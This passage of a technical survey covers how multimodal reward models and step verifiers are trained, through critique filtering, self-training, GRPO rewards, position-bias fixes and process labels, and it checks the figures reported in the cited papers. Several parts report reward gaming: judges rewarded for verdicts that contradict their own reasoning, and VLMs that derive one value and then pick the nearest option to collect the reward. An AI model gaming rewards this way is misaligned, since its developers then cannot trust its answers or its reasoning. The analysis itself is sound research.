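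Most of this loss comes from the critique because it has more tokens. Suppose a critique has 40 tokens, the verifier gives each one a probability of 0.7, and it gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.8. The critique then contributes 14.3 to the loss and the verdict contributes 0.22. About 98% of the loss comes from the wording of the critique, so the quality of the training critiques matters a great deal.

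In *Generative Verifiers*, the second term trained the verifier to produce correct solutions to the math problems, because learning to solve a problem might help a model check other solutions. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason for using the term in VL-GenRM, but the examples they list for it pair the chosen answers with their critiques and "Yes" labels. If the model is again trained to produce the critique and verdict, the term just gives the positive examples extra weight.

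That would make the verifier more likely to answer "Yes". With equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers, a verifier that couldn't tell them apart would minimise its loss by giving "Yes" a probability of (1 + λ) / (2 + λ). With λ = 0.5, this is 0.6 instead of 0.5. The bias would have little effect on ranking, since it raises the scores of both answers, but a score of 0.6 would no longer mean that an answer had a 60% chance of being good.

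### Selecting critiques by their margin

After this first stage, the verifier writes its own training critiques. Each round uses 5,000 new samples and works as follows:

1. The verifier writes critiques of the chosen answer and the rejected answer.
2. For a critique c⁺ of the chosen answer and a critique c⁻ of the rejected one, the pipeline computes the margin, m = score(c⁺) − score(c⁻).
3. It keeps the two critiques if m is between 0.3 and 1 in the first round, or between 0.3 and 0.99 in the second.
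4. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the verifier on the critiques that remain, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

The paper doesn't define the score of a critique. The most natural reading is the probability of "Yes" after that critique, which is also how the verifier scores answers. This is an inference, but the upper limit of 1 supports it, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. On this reading, the first round has no real upper limit. Three pairs with made-up scores show how the rule works:

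| Score of c⁺ | Score of c⁻ | Margin | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | Keep | Keep |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Discard | Discard |
| 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.996 | Keep | Discard |

In the second pair, the critiques barely distinguish the answers. The verifier may have missed the error, or the answers may be about equally good. The third pair is so easy that the verifier has little left to learn from it, which is probably why the second round excludes such pairs. The answers "Skiing" and "Basketball" for the photograph of a snowy slope may be such a pair.

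The rule doesn't require both verdicts to be correct. If the preferred answer scores 0.95 and the rejected answer scores 0.60, the margin is 0.35 and the pair passes, even though the verifier rates the rejected answer as more likely good than bad. If the pipeline then attaches the label "No" to the rejected answer's critique, the verifier learns to reject an answer after a critique that doesn't sufficiently support rejection. Requiring the preferred answer to score above 0.5 and the rejected answer to score below 0.5 would prevent this.

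The verifier's critiques also depart from the original instructions. For the answer "Skiing", the verifier begins by stating that the response is correct, although the first prompt told the 72B model not to judge correctness. There is probably little else to write about a correct one-word answer. For the zebra description, the verifier criticises the missing tail, which is not a crucial error. Neither habit necessarily leads to a wrong verdict, and the margin rule doesn't penalise them.

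### Results of the two rounds

Zhang and colleagues report these accuracies on VL-RewardBench for the Qwen model:

| Stage | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked pairs, no critiques | 51.4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 67.3 |
| Fine-tuning on critiques | 54.6 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| Round 1 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 58.8 | 72.2 |
| Round 2 | 53.0 | 83.6 | 57.9 | 72.6 |

Fine-tuning on the 72B model's critiques mostly improved reasoning. Training the verifier on its own critiques then improved hallucination detection but made reasoning worse. Over the two rounds, the verifier judged about 38 more hallucination pairs correctly, but about 14 fewer reasoning pairs and 3 fewer general ones, for a net gain of 21 out of 1,250. If each category had the same number of pairs, overall accuracy would hardly have changed.

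The margin rule may explain this trade-off. A critique that correctly names an absent object makes a "No" very likely and produces a large margin, while a critique of a long calculation may leave the verifier uncertain. Filtering by margin would fill the new training data with critiques of object errors. Zhang and colleagues don't report which pairs passed the filter, or how many. They also don't compare filtered critiques with unfiltered ones, so the extra 5,000 samples in each round might have produced the same improvement without filtering.

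Round 2 added only 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to saturation in their current setup and expect further rounds to help with larger models and more data. They may be right, but they report the effect of the rounds on this benchmark only for Qwen. Their InternVL result for the full method is identical to the one for fine-tuning on critiques, so it apparently includes no further rounds.

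The paper also gives two sets of results for the finished Qwen verifier. The main text reports 72.3% accuracy overall and 58.8% on reasoning, while a table in the appendix reports 70.2% and 54.4%. The 72.3% does not exactly match the result of either round. If the 70.2% is correct, the finished verifier is slightly less accurate than it was before the rounds began, when it scored 70.9%. If the two sets come from separate training or test runs, results vary between runs by more than the 1.7 points that the rounds added.

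### A judge that learns only from itself

A 72B model wrote VL-GenRM's first critiques, but Lin and colleagues did without a stronger teacher altogether. Their judge, built on the 11B version of Llama 3.2, compares two answers and explains its reasoning before it chooses. In each round of training:

1. The current judge evaluates each synthetic pair several times, with the better answer first in some judgements and second in others.
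2. The pipeline discards any judgement that picks the wrong answer, and keeps a pair only if the judge can pick the right one in both orders.
3. Lin and colleagues fine-tune the judge on the remaining explanations and verdicts, and the new judge starts the next round.

Checking both orders is a good way to remove position bias. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 20 of 100 pairs and always picks the first answer in the others. If the better answer always came first, all 100 pairs would pass a filter that checked only that order, but only the 20 it recognises would pass a filter that checked both. The filter is less effective against random guesses. If the judge tossed a coin for each order in the other 80 pairs, about 20 of them would still pass, and half of the explanations in the training set would accompany lucky guesses. Sampling more judgements per order would give guesses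 more chances to pass.

In the first round, 19% of the data passed. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs, so the original model probably had a strong position bias or often failed to give a usable verdict. By the fourth round, 43% passed, which gave the later judges more training data as well as better explanations.

The judge's accuracy rose unevenly. The overall figures here are averages across the benchmark's categories:

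| Round | VL-RewardBench, average | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Multimodal RewardBench, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.3 | 29.7 | 30.4 | 54.9 | 49.9 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 39.8 | 36.2 | 59.6 | 51.9 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 45.3 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 52.1 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 61.2 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 59.6 | 53.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the final VL-RewardBench average as 0.51, but the results by round give 0.538. Hallucination accuracy rose by almost 17 points in the second round, fell by 10 in the third and then recovered most of the loss. A 10-point change is about 77 pairs, too many for the choice of test questions to explain, so training seems unstable. The result could therefore depend heavily on when training stops.

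Part of the total gain may come from a low baseline score. The VL-GenRM paper lists the same 11B Llama model at 33.3%, 38.4% and 56.6% on the three categories, an average of 42.8%. From that baseline, the improvement would be 11 points instead of 15.5.

On Multimodal RewardBench, most of the gain came from visual question answering, which rose from 56.5% to 68.9%. Safety rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, which isn't surprising, since Lin and colleagues didn't generate any harmful answers for the judge's training pairs.

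The final judge scores well below VL-GenRM on hallucination (51.4% against 82.4%) but slightly above it on reasoning (59.6% against 58.8%). The projects used different base models and pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a 72B teacher. It suggests that VL-GenRM is better mainly at checking what an image contains.

### Right verdicts from wrong critiques

Filtering critiques by their verdicts doesn't check whether their reasoning is true. One of Lin and colleagues' examples compares two descriptions of a red double-decker bus, one of which calls it blue. In the first round, the judge treats both colours as correct and prefers the red description because it is more detailed. The verdict is right, so the explanation could enter the training set if the judge also chose the red description with the answers swapped. It would then teach the next judge to reward detail and accept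 contradictory claims about colour. By the third round, the judge gives the wrong colour as its reason for rejecting the blue description.

To see whether explanations improved in general, Lin and colleagues compared the earlier and later explanations for 20 randomly chosen examples, without knowing which round each came from. The later explanation was better in 11 cases and the earlier one in 2. Even with so few examples, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. But a better explanation may still contain false statements, and the comparison doesn't measure how many of the later explanations were sound.

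Bad critiques of rejected answers are especially likely to pass the filter, because almost any complaint can lead to a "No". Suppose that 60 out of 100 critiques identify the real error, and 95% of those lead to a "No". The other 40 make false or trivial complaints, and 70% of them also lead to a "No". The filter then keeps 57 good critiques and 28 bad ones, so the bad share falls only from 40% to 33%. VL-GenRM's margin offers some protection, since a verifier that criticizes every answer will give low scores to the chosen answers too. It doesn't help against a false complaint about the rejected answer alone, such as criticizing the deer description for not mentioning a river that isn't there.

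*Generative Verifiers* describes the same problem in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that critiques were often poor even after they had removed those with the wrong verdict, because a guessed verdict is right half the time. They therefore showed the model that wrote the critiques a reference solution, which made it easier to find the exact step that went wrong, and then still filtered the critiques by verdict. They left the reference solution out of the verifier's training inputs, so the verifier learned to write critiques without one.

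The closest equivalent for a photograph would be a trustworthy description of it. VL-GenRM's object list was a partial substitute when the 72B model wrote the first critiques, but in later rounds the verifier wrote its critiques from the image, question and answer alone. The detectors could have checked those critiques too. If a critique faults an answer for leaving out a river, a detector can check whether the image contains one. This would catch invented objects, but not other kinds of mistake.

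Filtering also removes the cases that the verifier most needs to learn. If it can't distinguish two answers, the margin is small and the filter drops the pair, so the verifier doesn't train on what it misread. In Lin and colleagues' fourth round, 57% of the data still failed the filter. Some of those pairs probably had wrong labels that the verifier correctly disagreed with, but others must have contained real errors that it couldn't yet detect. Supervised fine-tuning on successful critiques ignores the failures, while reinforcement learning can also use them to make bad judgements less likely.

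## Training judges with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a judge from preference labels, without written critiques as targets. The judge receives an image, a question and two answers, writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict such as "1" or "2". A simple program compares the verdict with the preference label and awards a point if they match. Most systems add a smaller reward for following a fixed format, so the program can find the verdict.

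With this kind of reward, which researchers call verifiable, the program checks only that the verdict agrees with the label. If GPT-4V mislabelled a pair because it misread a photograph, the program rewards the judge for giving the same wrong verdict.

### One update with four judgements

Suppose that a judge compares the zebra and deer descriptions, with the accurate one shown first, and that GRPO samples four judgements. In Wang and colleagues' scheme for UnifiedReward-Think, the verdict and the format are worth one point each. All four judgements follow the format:

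| Reasoning | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal has stripes, so the first description is right | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Both descriptions are accurate, but the first is more detailed | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Both descriptions are accurate, but the second reads better | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| The animal has spots, so the second description is right | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The advantage of a judgement is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

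advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The update makes every token of the first two judgements more probable and every token of the last two less probable. To keep the change small, GRPO clips the ratio between a judgement's new and old probabilities, so raising a good judgement's probability far above its old value brings no further benefit. It also applies a penalty that grows as the judge moves away from a frozen reference copy.

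The size of each advantage depends on how many of the four judgements are correct. If only one were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would get −0.58 each. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, the rewards would be equal and the judge would learn nothing from the pair. With GRPO, the judge therefore learns most from pairs that it gets right only some of the time. This is one reason to save difficult pairs for the reinforcement stage, as R1-Reward and UnifiedReward-Think both do.

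### Compared with supervised fine-tuning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the cleanest comparison with SFT in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*. They took about 40,000 comparisons from LLaVA-Critic's training set and removed GPT-4o's explanations and evaluation criteria, leaving the image, the question, the two answers and the label. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this data with reinforcement learning and no SFT beforehand. The verdict counts for 90% of the reward and the format for 10%. They also fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same comparisons with the explanations included.

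| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to reason first | 52.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT on 40,000 comparisons | 51.9 | 72.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, format reward only | 55.6 | 69.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, full reward | 61.5 | 74.7 |
| SFT on all 113,000 examples, then reinforcement learning | 57.9 | 77.0 |

On VL-RewardBench, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by 9.6 points, or about 120 pairs. On the MM-RLHF benchmark, it led by 2.6 points, which is only about four of 170 pairs. Fine-tuning on the explanations before reinforcement learning helped on one benchmark and hurt on the other.

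Over a third of the gain on VL-RewardBench came from the format reward, which carries no information about which answer is better. Perhaps the model could already compare answers to some extent and did so more reliably once it had learned to reason before every verdict. The other 5.9 points came from rewarding correct verdicts.

This comparison uses the same base model and pairs for both methods, but the SFT examples put the verdict before the explanation, while reinforcement learning required the reasoning to come first. SFT might have done better if its examples had also put the explanation first.

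UnifiedReward-Think used SFT and reinforcement learning one after the other. Its base model, UnifiedReward, could already judge both answers about images and generated images and videos. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of GPT-4o comparing generated images, to teach it the format. The model then judged a much larger set of pairs. They fine-tuned it on its correct judgements and used GRPO on the pairs it had got wrong. These are the accuracies on VL-RewardBench:

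| Stage | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 76.5 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| After the GPT-4o examples | 76.0 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| After SFT on its own correct judgements | 77.6 | 64.9 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| After GRPO | 78.1 | 72.7 | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO on verdicts only | 77.8 | 59.1 | 65.5 | 67.4 |

The averages are safer to use here than the overall accuracies, which don't match the paper's category figures. The paper reports overall accuracies of 67.5% for UnifiedReward and 73.8% for the finished model, but weighting the categories by size, with hallucination at 60% of the benchmark, gives about 63% and 72%.

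SFT on correct judgements and GRPO each added about 8 points on hallucination and little elsewhere. The two stages used different pairs, so these gains don't show whether GRPO is better than SFT. In the last row, GRPO on verdicts alone added only one point on hallucination, which suggests that the written reasoning mattered in training. Yet the finished model hardly needs to write its reasoning down, since it still averaged 71.3% when it gave its verdicts directly. If that holds for other judges, developers could train with reasoning and leave it out in use, which would save most of the computation that a written judgement requires.

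### Keeping training stable

A preference pair has only two possible verdicts, so a judge soon gets most of its training pairs right. Zhang and colleagues found that this can make training unstable. For R1-Reward, they first tried Reinforce++, an algorithm that standardises advantages over a whole batch instead of within a group. Training collapsed around step 150, and the model began to output garbled text.

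One cause was dividing by the standard deviation. If 255 of 256 judgements in a batch are correct, the standard deviation is only 0.06. The one wrong judgement gets an advantage of about −16, while each correct one gets +0.06, so a single example can dominate the update. Zhang and colleagues' version, StableReinforce, sets any advantage beyond ±3 to zero.

This remedy has a cost that they don't discuss. If rewards are only 0 or 1 and a share w of the judgements are wrong, each wrong judgement has an advantage of

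−√((1 − w) / w),

which goes beyond −3 when w falls below 10%. From then on, the filter removes every wrong judgement and the judge learns only from its successes, much as in rejection sampling. R1-Reward's rewards take more than two values, so the threshold isn't exactly 10% in practice. MJ1 avoids the problem by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The one wrong judgement in 256 would then get an advantage of about −1.

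The other cause was the probability ratio. Standard clipping limits the benefit of making a good judgement more probable, but not the penalty when a bad one becomes more probable. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the log-probability of a token rises from −10 to −0.1. The ratio is e^9.9, or about 20,000, and an advantage of −1 produces a loss of the same size. StableReinforce caps the ratio at 1,000 before computing the exponential, which prevents overflow. It also stops the token from affecting the update, because a capped ratio no longer varies with the model's weights.

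Zhang and colleagues trained R1-Reward from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 200,000 pairs, about half of them from MM-RLHF. The reinforcement stage took 12 hours on four H800 GPUs and made the judgements about 15% shorter than the base model's. They report 71.9% on VL-RewardBench, and 76.5% with a majority vote over 15 judgements. At least one of the 15 was almost always correct, but random guessing between two choices would achieve this more than 99.9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for their suggestion that the model could eventually classify every pair.

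The gains over SFT that the BaseReward comparison credits to R1-Reward's reinforcement stage are uncertain, given the model's near-chance scores in the *DT2IT-MRM* retest.

### Can a correct verdict hide a bad critique?

Rewarding only the verdict leaves the reasoning unchecked, just as filtering critiques by their verdicts does. In the GRPO example, the judgement that missed the deer and chose the first description for its detail got the same advantage as the one that noticed the stripes.

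Zhang and colleagues saw an extreme form of this while training R1-Reward. The reasoning sometimes concluded that the second answer was better, and the verdict was then "1". When "1" happened to match the label, training reinforced the contradiction. They added a referee, an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check that the verdict follows from the reasoning. The reward became

result × (1 + 0.5 × consistency) + 0.5 × format,

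where each term is 0 or 1. A correct, consistent and properly formatted judgement earns 2, a correct but inconsistent one earns 1.5, and a wrong one earns at most 0.5. Consistency counts only when the verdict is right, so the judge can't profit from a coherent argument for the wrong answer. But the referee doesn't test whether the argument is true. The judgement that praised the detail and overlooked the deer would still earn 2.

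Wang and colleagues argue that the structure of UnifiedReward-Think's reasoning makes correct verdicts trustworthy. The judge scores each candidate on several aspects, such as factual correctness and clarity, and adds up the scores to reach its verdict. But this doesn't ensure that the scores reflect the image. A judge could give an accurate description and an inaccurate one the same score for factual correctness, and still choose the accurate one because it gave that description a higher score for clarity.

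In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) test part of the judge's reasoning directly. Their judge, Proxy-GRM, first writes a rubric, a list of criteria for comparing the two answers, then assesses the answers against it and gives a verdict. During training, a second model, the proxy, receives the image, the question, both answers and the rubric, but not the judge's assessment or verdict. The judge gets a bonus if the proxy also picks the right answer.

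The judge receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, another +1 or −1 depending on whether the proxy's verdict is correct, and 0.5 for proper formatting. A properly formatted response with a correct verdict therefore receives 2.5 if the proxy is also correct and 0.5 if the rubric misleads it. The proxy can often choose correctly without the rubric, but GRPO cancels much of the effect this has on training, because when the proxy reaches the same verdict with every rubric in a group, its reward doesn't change the advantages.

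Qiu and colleagues trained the judge and the proxy from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model writing the initial examples. The accuracies were:

| Version | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 69.5 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
| Reinforcement learning without the proxy | 72.2 | 85.3 | 82.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with the proxy | 75.2 | 85.6 | 82.9 |

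The second version had 35,000 more examples than the first, so the first two rows aren't a fair test of reinforcement learning. The last two rows are a fairer comparison. Their totals differ by the 5,000 examples used to train the proxy, so the judge itself was probably trained on the same pairs in both. The proxy reward added 3 points on VL-RewardBench and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks.

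Qiu and colleagues also gave rubrics from the trained judge, Proxy-GRM, to models that had played no part in its training. On VL-RewardBench, an untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 36.9% with its own rubrics, 52.3% with rubrics from a version of the judge trained without the proxy, and 54.1% with Proxy-GRM's. For two other evaluators, the proxy reward added 0.4 and 2.0 points. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, after SFT on a strong teacher's examples, therefore produced rubrics that were nearly as useful to other models, which weakens the case for the proxy.

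The judge scored 75.2% on VL-RewardBench with a proxy trained only with SFT, but 73.4% when the proxy was given further reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the verdict makes a model's evaluation process less consistent, so it follows rubrics less faithfully. The reinforced proxy may also have learned to judge the answers for itself and paid less attention to the rubric, which would make it a worse test of the rubric's quality. A weak proxy can also reduce the judge's accuracy, which fell to 76.5% on the MM-RLHF benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

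Proxy-GRM only partly answers the objection, because the proxy never reads the judge's assessment. A rubric that requires the answer to identify the animal correctly would pass even if the judge's assessment then described the zebra as spotted. The judge could also put its verdict into the rubric, for example by writing that the better answer should mention a zebra, and the proxy would then follow that verdict instead of testing it.

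### Observations, claims and checks

MJ1 makes the judge commit to what it sees before it evaluates anything. Kumar and colleagues designed the order around evidence that VLMs pay less attention to an image as they generate more text. The judge works in five steps:

1. It describes the images in the prompt and in each answer.
2. It lists the claims that each answer makes.
3. It checks each claim against its own description.
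4. It compares the answers on criteria for the task, such as accuracy or faithfulness to an editing instruction.
5. It gives each answer a different score from 1 to 10.

For the deer description, the first step should record stripes, and the third should find that "brown and white spots" contradicts them. This order helped a little even without training. On 500 examples from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the base model's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning, though the second gain is only eight or nine examples.

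Kumar and colleagues then trained the judge with SFT and GRPO on 70,000 pairs, more than half of them comparisons of edited images. The base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, compared with 76.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The two are effectively tied, since the difference is about 28 of the 4,000 examples. MJ1 did better on generated and edited images, which made up most of its training data, while Gemini did better on visual reasoning and on answers that mix text and images. Kumar and colleagues give no score for MJ1 after SFT alone, so the contribution of reinforcement learning is unknown.

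### Position bias

Early in training, MJ1 chose answer A about twice as often as answer B, although each was the better answer in half of the pairs. A judge with this bias can be right on at most 83% of pairs, because it chooses B in only a third of them.

Balancing the labels, as Zhang and colleagues did for R1-Reward, stops the judge from earning more reward by always choosing one position, but it does little to remove an existing position bias. When the judge can't tell two responses apart, always choosing the same position earns as much reward on average as guessing at random, so the verdict reward doesn't correct the bias.

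Kumar and colleagues therefore added a reward for choosing the same answer when the two answers swapped positions. They swapped the inputs and all references to A and B in the judge's descriptions, claims and checks. The judge then generated a new evaluation and new scores from that point. If it still preferred the same answer, it earned one point, the same as for a correct verdict. With this reward, the judge chose A and B almost equally often.

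The swap doesn't repeat the whole judgement, so if the judge described the first image more carefully than the second, that imbalance would carry over into the swapped version. Kumar and colleagues also define the reward so that it doesn't depend on the label. A wrong verdict that holds after the swap receives the same reward as a correct one that doesn't. By contrast, J1, the text-only judge that inspired the method, receives its consistency reward only when it is right in both orders.

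A judge could also earn the reward with consistent reasoning that has nothing to do with the image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it would be difficult to sustain. When they replaced each image with one from another example, the untrained model's consistency was lower than with a blank image. This suggests that the measure responds to a conflict between the image and the text, though a model trained to maximise it might behave differently.

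### Learning to judge from text first

People have labelled far more preferences between text answers than between answers about images. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MSRL*, use these text preferences to train a multimodal judge in three stages:

1. The judge learns the format from 40,000 text examples with explanations, and then does reinforcement learning on 400,000 text preferences. The parts of the model that process images stay frozen.
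2. The judge does reinforcement learning on 20,000 multimodal pairs in which a caption by GPT-5 replaces each image or video. It then learns to carry this skill over to images. With the captions available, it writes several judgements of each example, and a filter keeps a confident one that agrees with the majority. SFT trains the judge to produce the caption and that judgement from the image alone.
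3. The judge does reinforcement learning on 20,000 multimodal pairs with the original images and videos.

The finished MSRL judge averaged 75.9% across the VL-RewardBench categories, compared with 66.6% for a generative judge trained only on the multimodal preferences. Both judges started from InternVL3.5-8B and used the same multimodal preferences, but MSRL also used 400,000 text preferences, so the 9.3-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of using reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

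Most of the gain seems to come from training on text. Without the first stage, the average fell to 68.8%, although that version also lost the SFT that taught it the format. Removing the final stage, which uses images, lowered the average less, to 72.6%. The full method raised accuracy by 18.2 points on general questions, 6.0 on reasoning and only 3.7 on hallucination. This makes sense if text preferences mainly teach a judge what makes an answer helpful and well argued. Spotting a wrong colour or an object that isn't in the image still depends on reading the image correctly.

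Flex-Judge takes a simpler approach and fine-tunes a judge on text-only reasoning data. Its training is supervised, but it relies on the same assumption that judging skills learned from text will transfer to images.

### Judges that also answer questions

Learning to judge can make a model better at answering questions. On benchmarks that mainly test question answering, Wang and colleagues report that LLaVA-Critic-R1 averaged 57.4, compared with 54.3 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a relative improvement of 5.7%. Two of the benchmarks measure judging, and without them the gain is about 3 points.

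Little of the improvement came from the format reward. Training on format alone slightly improved visual reasoning but not perception, while the full reward raised average scores on both. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing between two descriptions of a photograph forces the model to look for details that one of them gets wrong. Answering ability peaked at around step 350 of 400 and then began to decline.

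Training the same Qwen model to answer questions with reinforcement learning did not make it a better judge. The resulting model, ThinkLite-VL, scored 47.3% on VL-RewardBench, below the original's 50.7%. Further training on the judging data raised its score to 59.8% and slightly improved its answers. Training on judging first and answering second gave worse results on both tasks.

The best-known score from this work is 71.9% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. Much of that score probably comes from the starting model, MiMo-VL-RL, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The version built directly on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.2%, up from 50.6%.

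PhyCritic instead uses answering to help with judging, by having the judge answer the question before it evaluates other answers. R1-Reward sometimes does this too, although its reward doesn't require it. The judge can then compare the candidates with its own answer, but if that answer is wrong, the judge may reject a correct candidate that disagrees with it.

A model that can both answer and judge can select among its own answers. Wang and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic-R1 answer each question 128 times and compare the answers in a knockout tournament of 127 judgements. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 54.9% for a single answer to 64.0%, a relative gain of 16.5%. The version built on ThinkLite-VL had a relative gain of 11.1%, and the paper reports the average of the two gains, 13.8%.

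Some of that gain was possible without training a judge. Taking the most common of the 128 answers gave 58.3%, and using the original Qwen model to run the tournament gave 59.4%, so training the judge added 4.6 points. At least one of the 128 answers was correct for 93.9% of the questions, which means LLaVA-Critic-R1 often eliminated a correct answer. However, the 93.9% figure overstates what a perfect judge could achieve by sound reasoning, because 128 attempts at a multiple-choice question will include lucky guesses.

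## Verifying visual reasoning step by step

A verifier that checks only the final answer can't distinguish a lucky guess from a sound solution. A verifier that reads the whole solution can do better, but a single Yes or No doesn't show which step went wrong. VL-GenRM learned from a single verdict per answer, and its reasoning scores fell as it trained on its own critiques. A process reward model, or step verifier, scores each step of a solution separately.

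### A solution with one misread angle

Suppose a question gives angle A of a triangle as 40° and asks for the exterior angle at C. Angle B appears only in the diagram, which marks it as 75°. The options are 85°, 100°, 115° and 130°. A VLM answers:

| Step | Result | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The diagram marks angle B as 70° | 70° | **Faulty step**: the diagram shows 75° |
| 2. Angle C is 180° − 40° − 70° | 70° | Valid reasoning, false result |
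| 3. The exterior angle is 180° − 70° | 110° | Valid reasoning, false result |
| 4. The closest option is 115° | 115° | Right answer, no support |

A reward for correct answers gives this solution full marks. Without the options, the VLM would have answered 110° and received no reward, despite its two valid deductions. Neither score shows that the problem is in step 1.

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) found that VLMs trained only on final answers sometimes derive one value and then pick the nearest option. In another example, the reasoning arrives at −11 but the final answer is 10, which earns the reward because 10 is correct.

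*Grounding the Score* (2026) argues that most step verifiers score a step as if its reading of the image were reliable. Its method lists the visual claims behind each step, compares them with a structured description of the image, and adjusts the step's score according to how well they match. The false claim that angle B is 70° would conflict with the description if the description gave the correct angle.

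### Labels from sampled continuations

Training a step verifier requires a label for every step, which is expensive to get from people. If the final answer is known, a developer can estimate the labels automatically:

1. The policy writes a solution in steps.
2. Starting from each step, the policy finishes the solution several times.
3. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer.

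If 12 of 16 continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75.

VisualPRM, a step verifier with 8 billion parameters released in March 2025, was trained on about 400,000 examples with labels of this kind. It estimates each step's score from the image, the question and the solution so far. In best-of-N selection, it improved InternVL2.5-78B's results by 5.9 points across seven reasoning benchmarks, according to *VisualPRM400K* (2026). It also outperformed verifiers trained on whole solutions and the method of choosing the most common answer.

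These labels can be wrong because they measure whether the policy can still reach the answer rather than whether the step is true. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two resulting errors. A wrong step gets a good label if the policy later corrects itself, and a correct step gets a bad label if the policy later fails. In the triangle problem, the policy might look at the diagram again and use 75° in some continuations, and derive 110° and choose the nearest option in others. Both kinds of continuation would improve the misreading's label.

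Raising the score a step needs to count as correct doesn't solve this, because it can also reject correct steps in hard problems. Suppose the continuations after a faulty step guess among four options. The chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%, so a rule that requires only one success would almost always approve the step. Requiring more than half to succeed reduces the chance of approval to less than 1%. But if the policy succeeds only 30% of the time after a correct step in a hard problem, the stricter rule labels that step wrong 97% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) also warns that a stricter threshold can't simply remove the false positives and can make the verifier worse.

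### Labels from a stronger model

In *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025) compared continuation labels with a stronger model's judgements. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions in their dataset of about 290,000 examples, and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged whether each step was correct. For solutions with errors, the two kinds of label agreed only about 20% of the time. Verifiers trained on o4-mini's labels were better at selecting answers than those trained on continuation labels with a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. However, this approach again depends on a stronger model.

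About 86% of the errors that o4-mini found were in the description of the image, and the rest were in the reasoning. That share may not apply to charts or geometry, because more than two-thirds of the examples came from RAVEN, a collection of abstract visual puzzles.

Verifiers need labels for these perception errors too. Ong and colleagues built a test from 1,000 accurate image descriptions and 1,000 with one small mistake. Verifiers trained without perception labels tended to approve everything and scored 33.3, while those trained with them scored 66.8 and 70.3. Leaving perception errors out of the training data also lowered the average accuracy of answers selected from a 7B Qwen policy by more than 2 points, but by less than 1 point with a 32B policy. This comparison exaggerates the value of perception labels if removing them also removed the examples, since that would have cut the dataset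 by about two-thirds, according to its own figures.

Ong and colleagues' models are yes/no verifiers that generate "+" or "−" after a step. Surprisingly, they worked best when they gave a complete solution one score, which was 2 to 3 points better than averaging the step scores. Choosing the best next step at every point worked worst. Ong and colleagues attribute the weaker result from averaging to false positives, perhaps because most training steps were correct. Averaging also dilutes a single error. If the four triangle steps scored 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the solution would still average 0.6.

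The 7B verifier raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 50.0% to 54.0% when it scored whole solutions. Ong and colleagues also tested VisualPRM with four policies other than the InternVL model above. VisualPRM improved results on MathVision but lowered them by 1 to 2 points on MathVista, so its published gains may not carry over to every policy.

### VisualProcessBench

VisualProcessBench, released with VisualPRM, tests whether a verifier can find faulty steps in a solution. It has 2,866 solutions to problems from five benchmarks, four of them mathematical. People labelled each of the 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. The tests described here leave out the neutral steps.

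Researchers usually score verifiers by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps. For incorrect steps, F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are actually wrong with the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags. Because macro-F1 counts both kinds of step, a verifier can't score well by approving everything. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 51.0 without training as a verifier, GPT-4o scores 60.3 and VisualPRM scores about 62.2. Ong and colleagues' 3B verifier scores 61.9, higher than their 7B version's 58.6.

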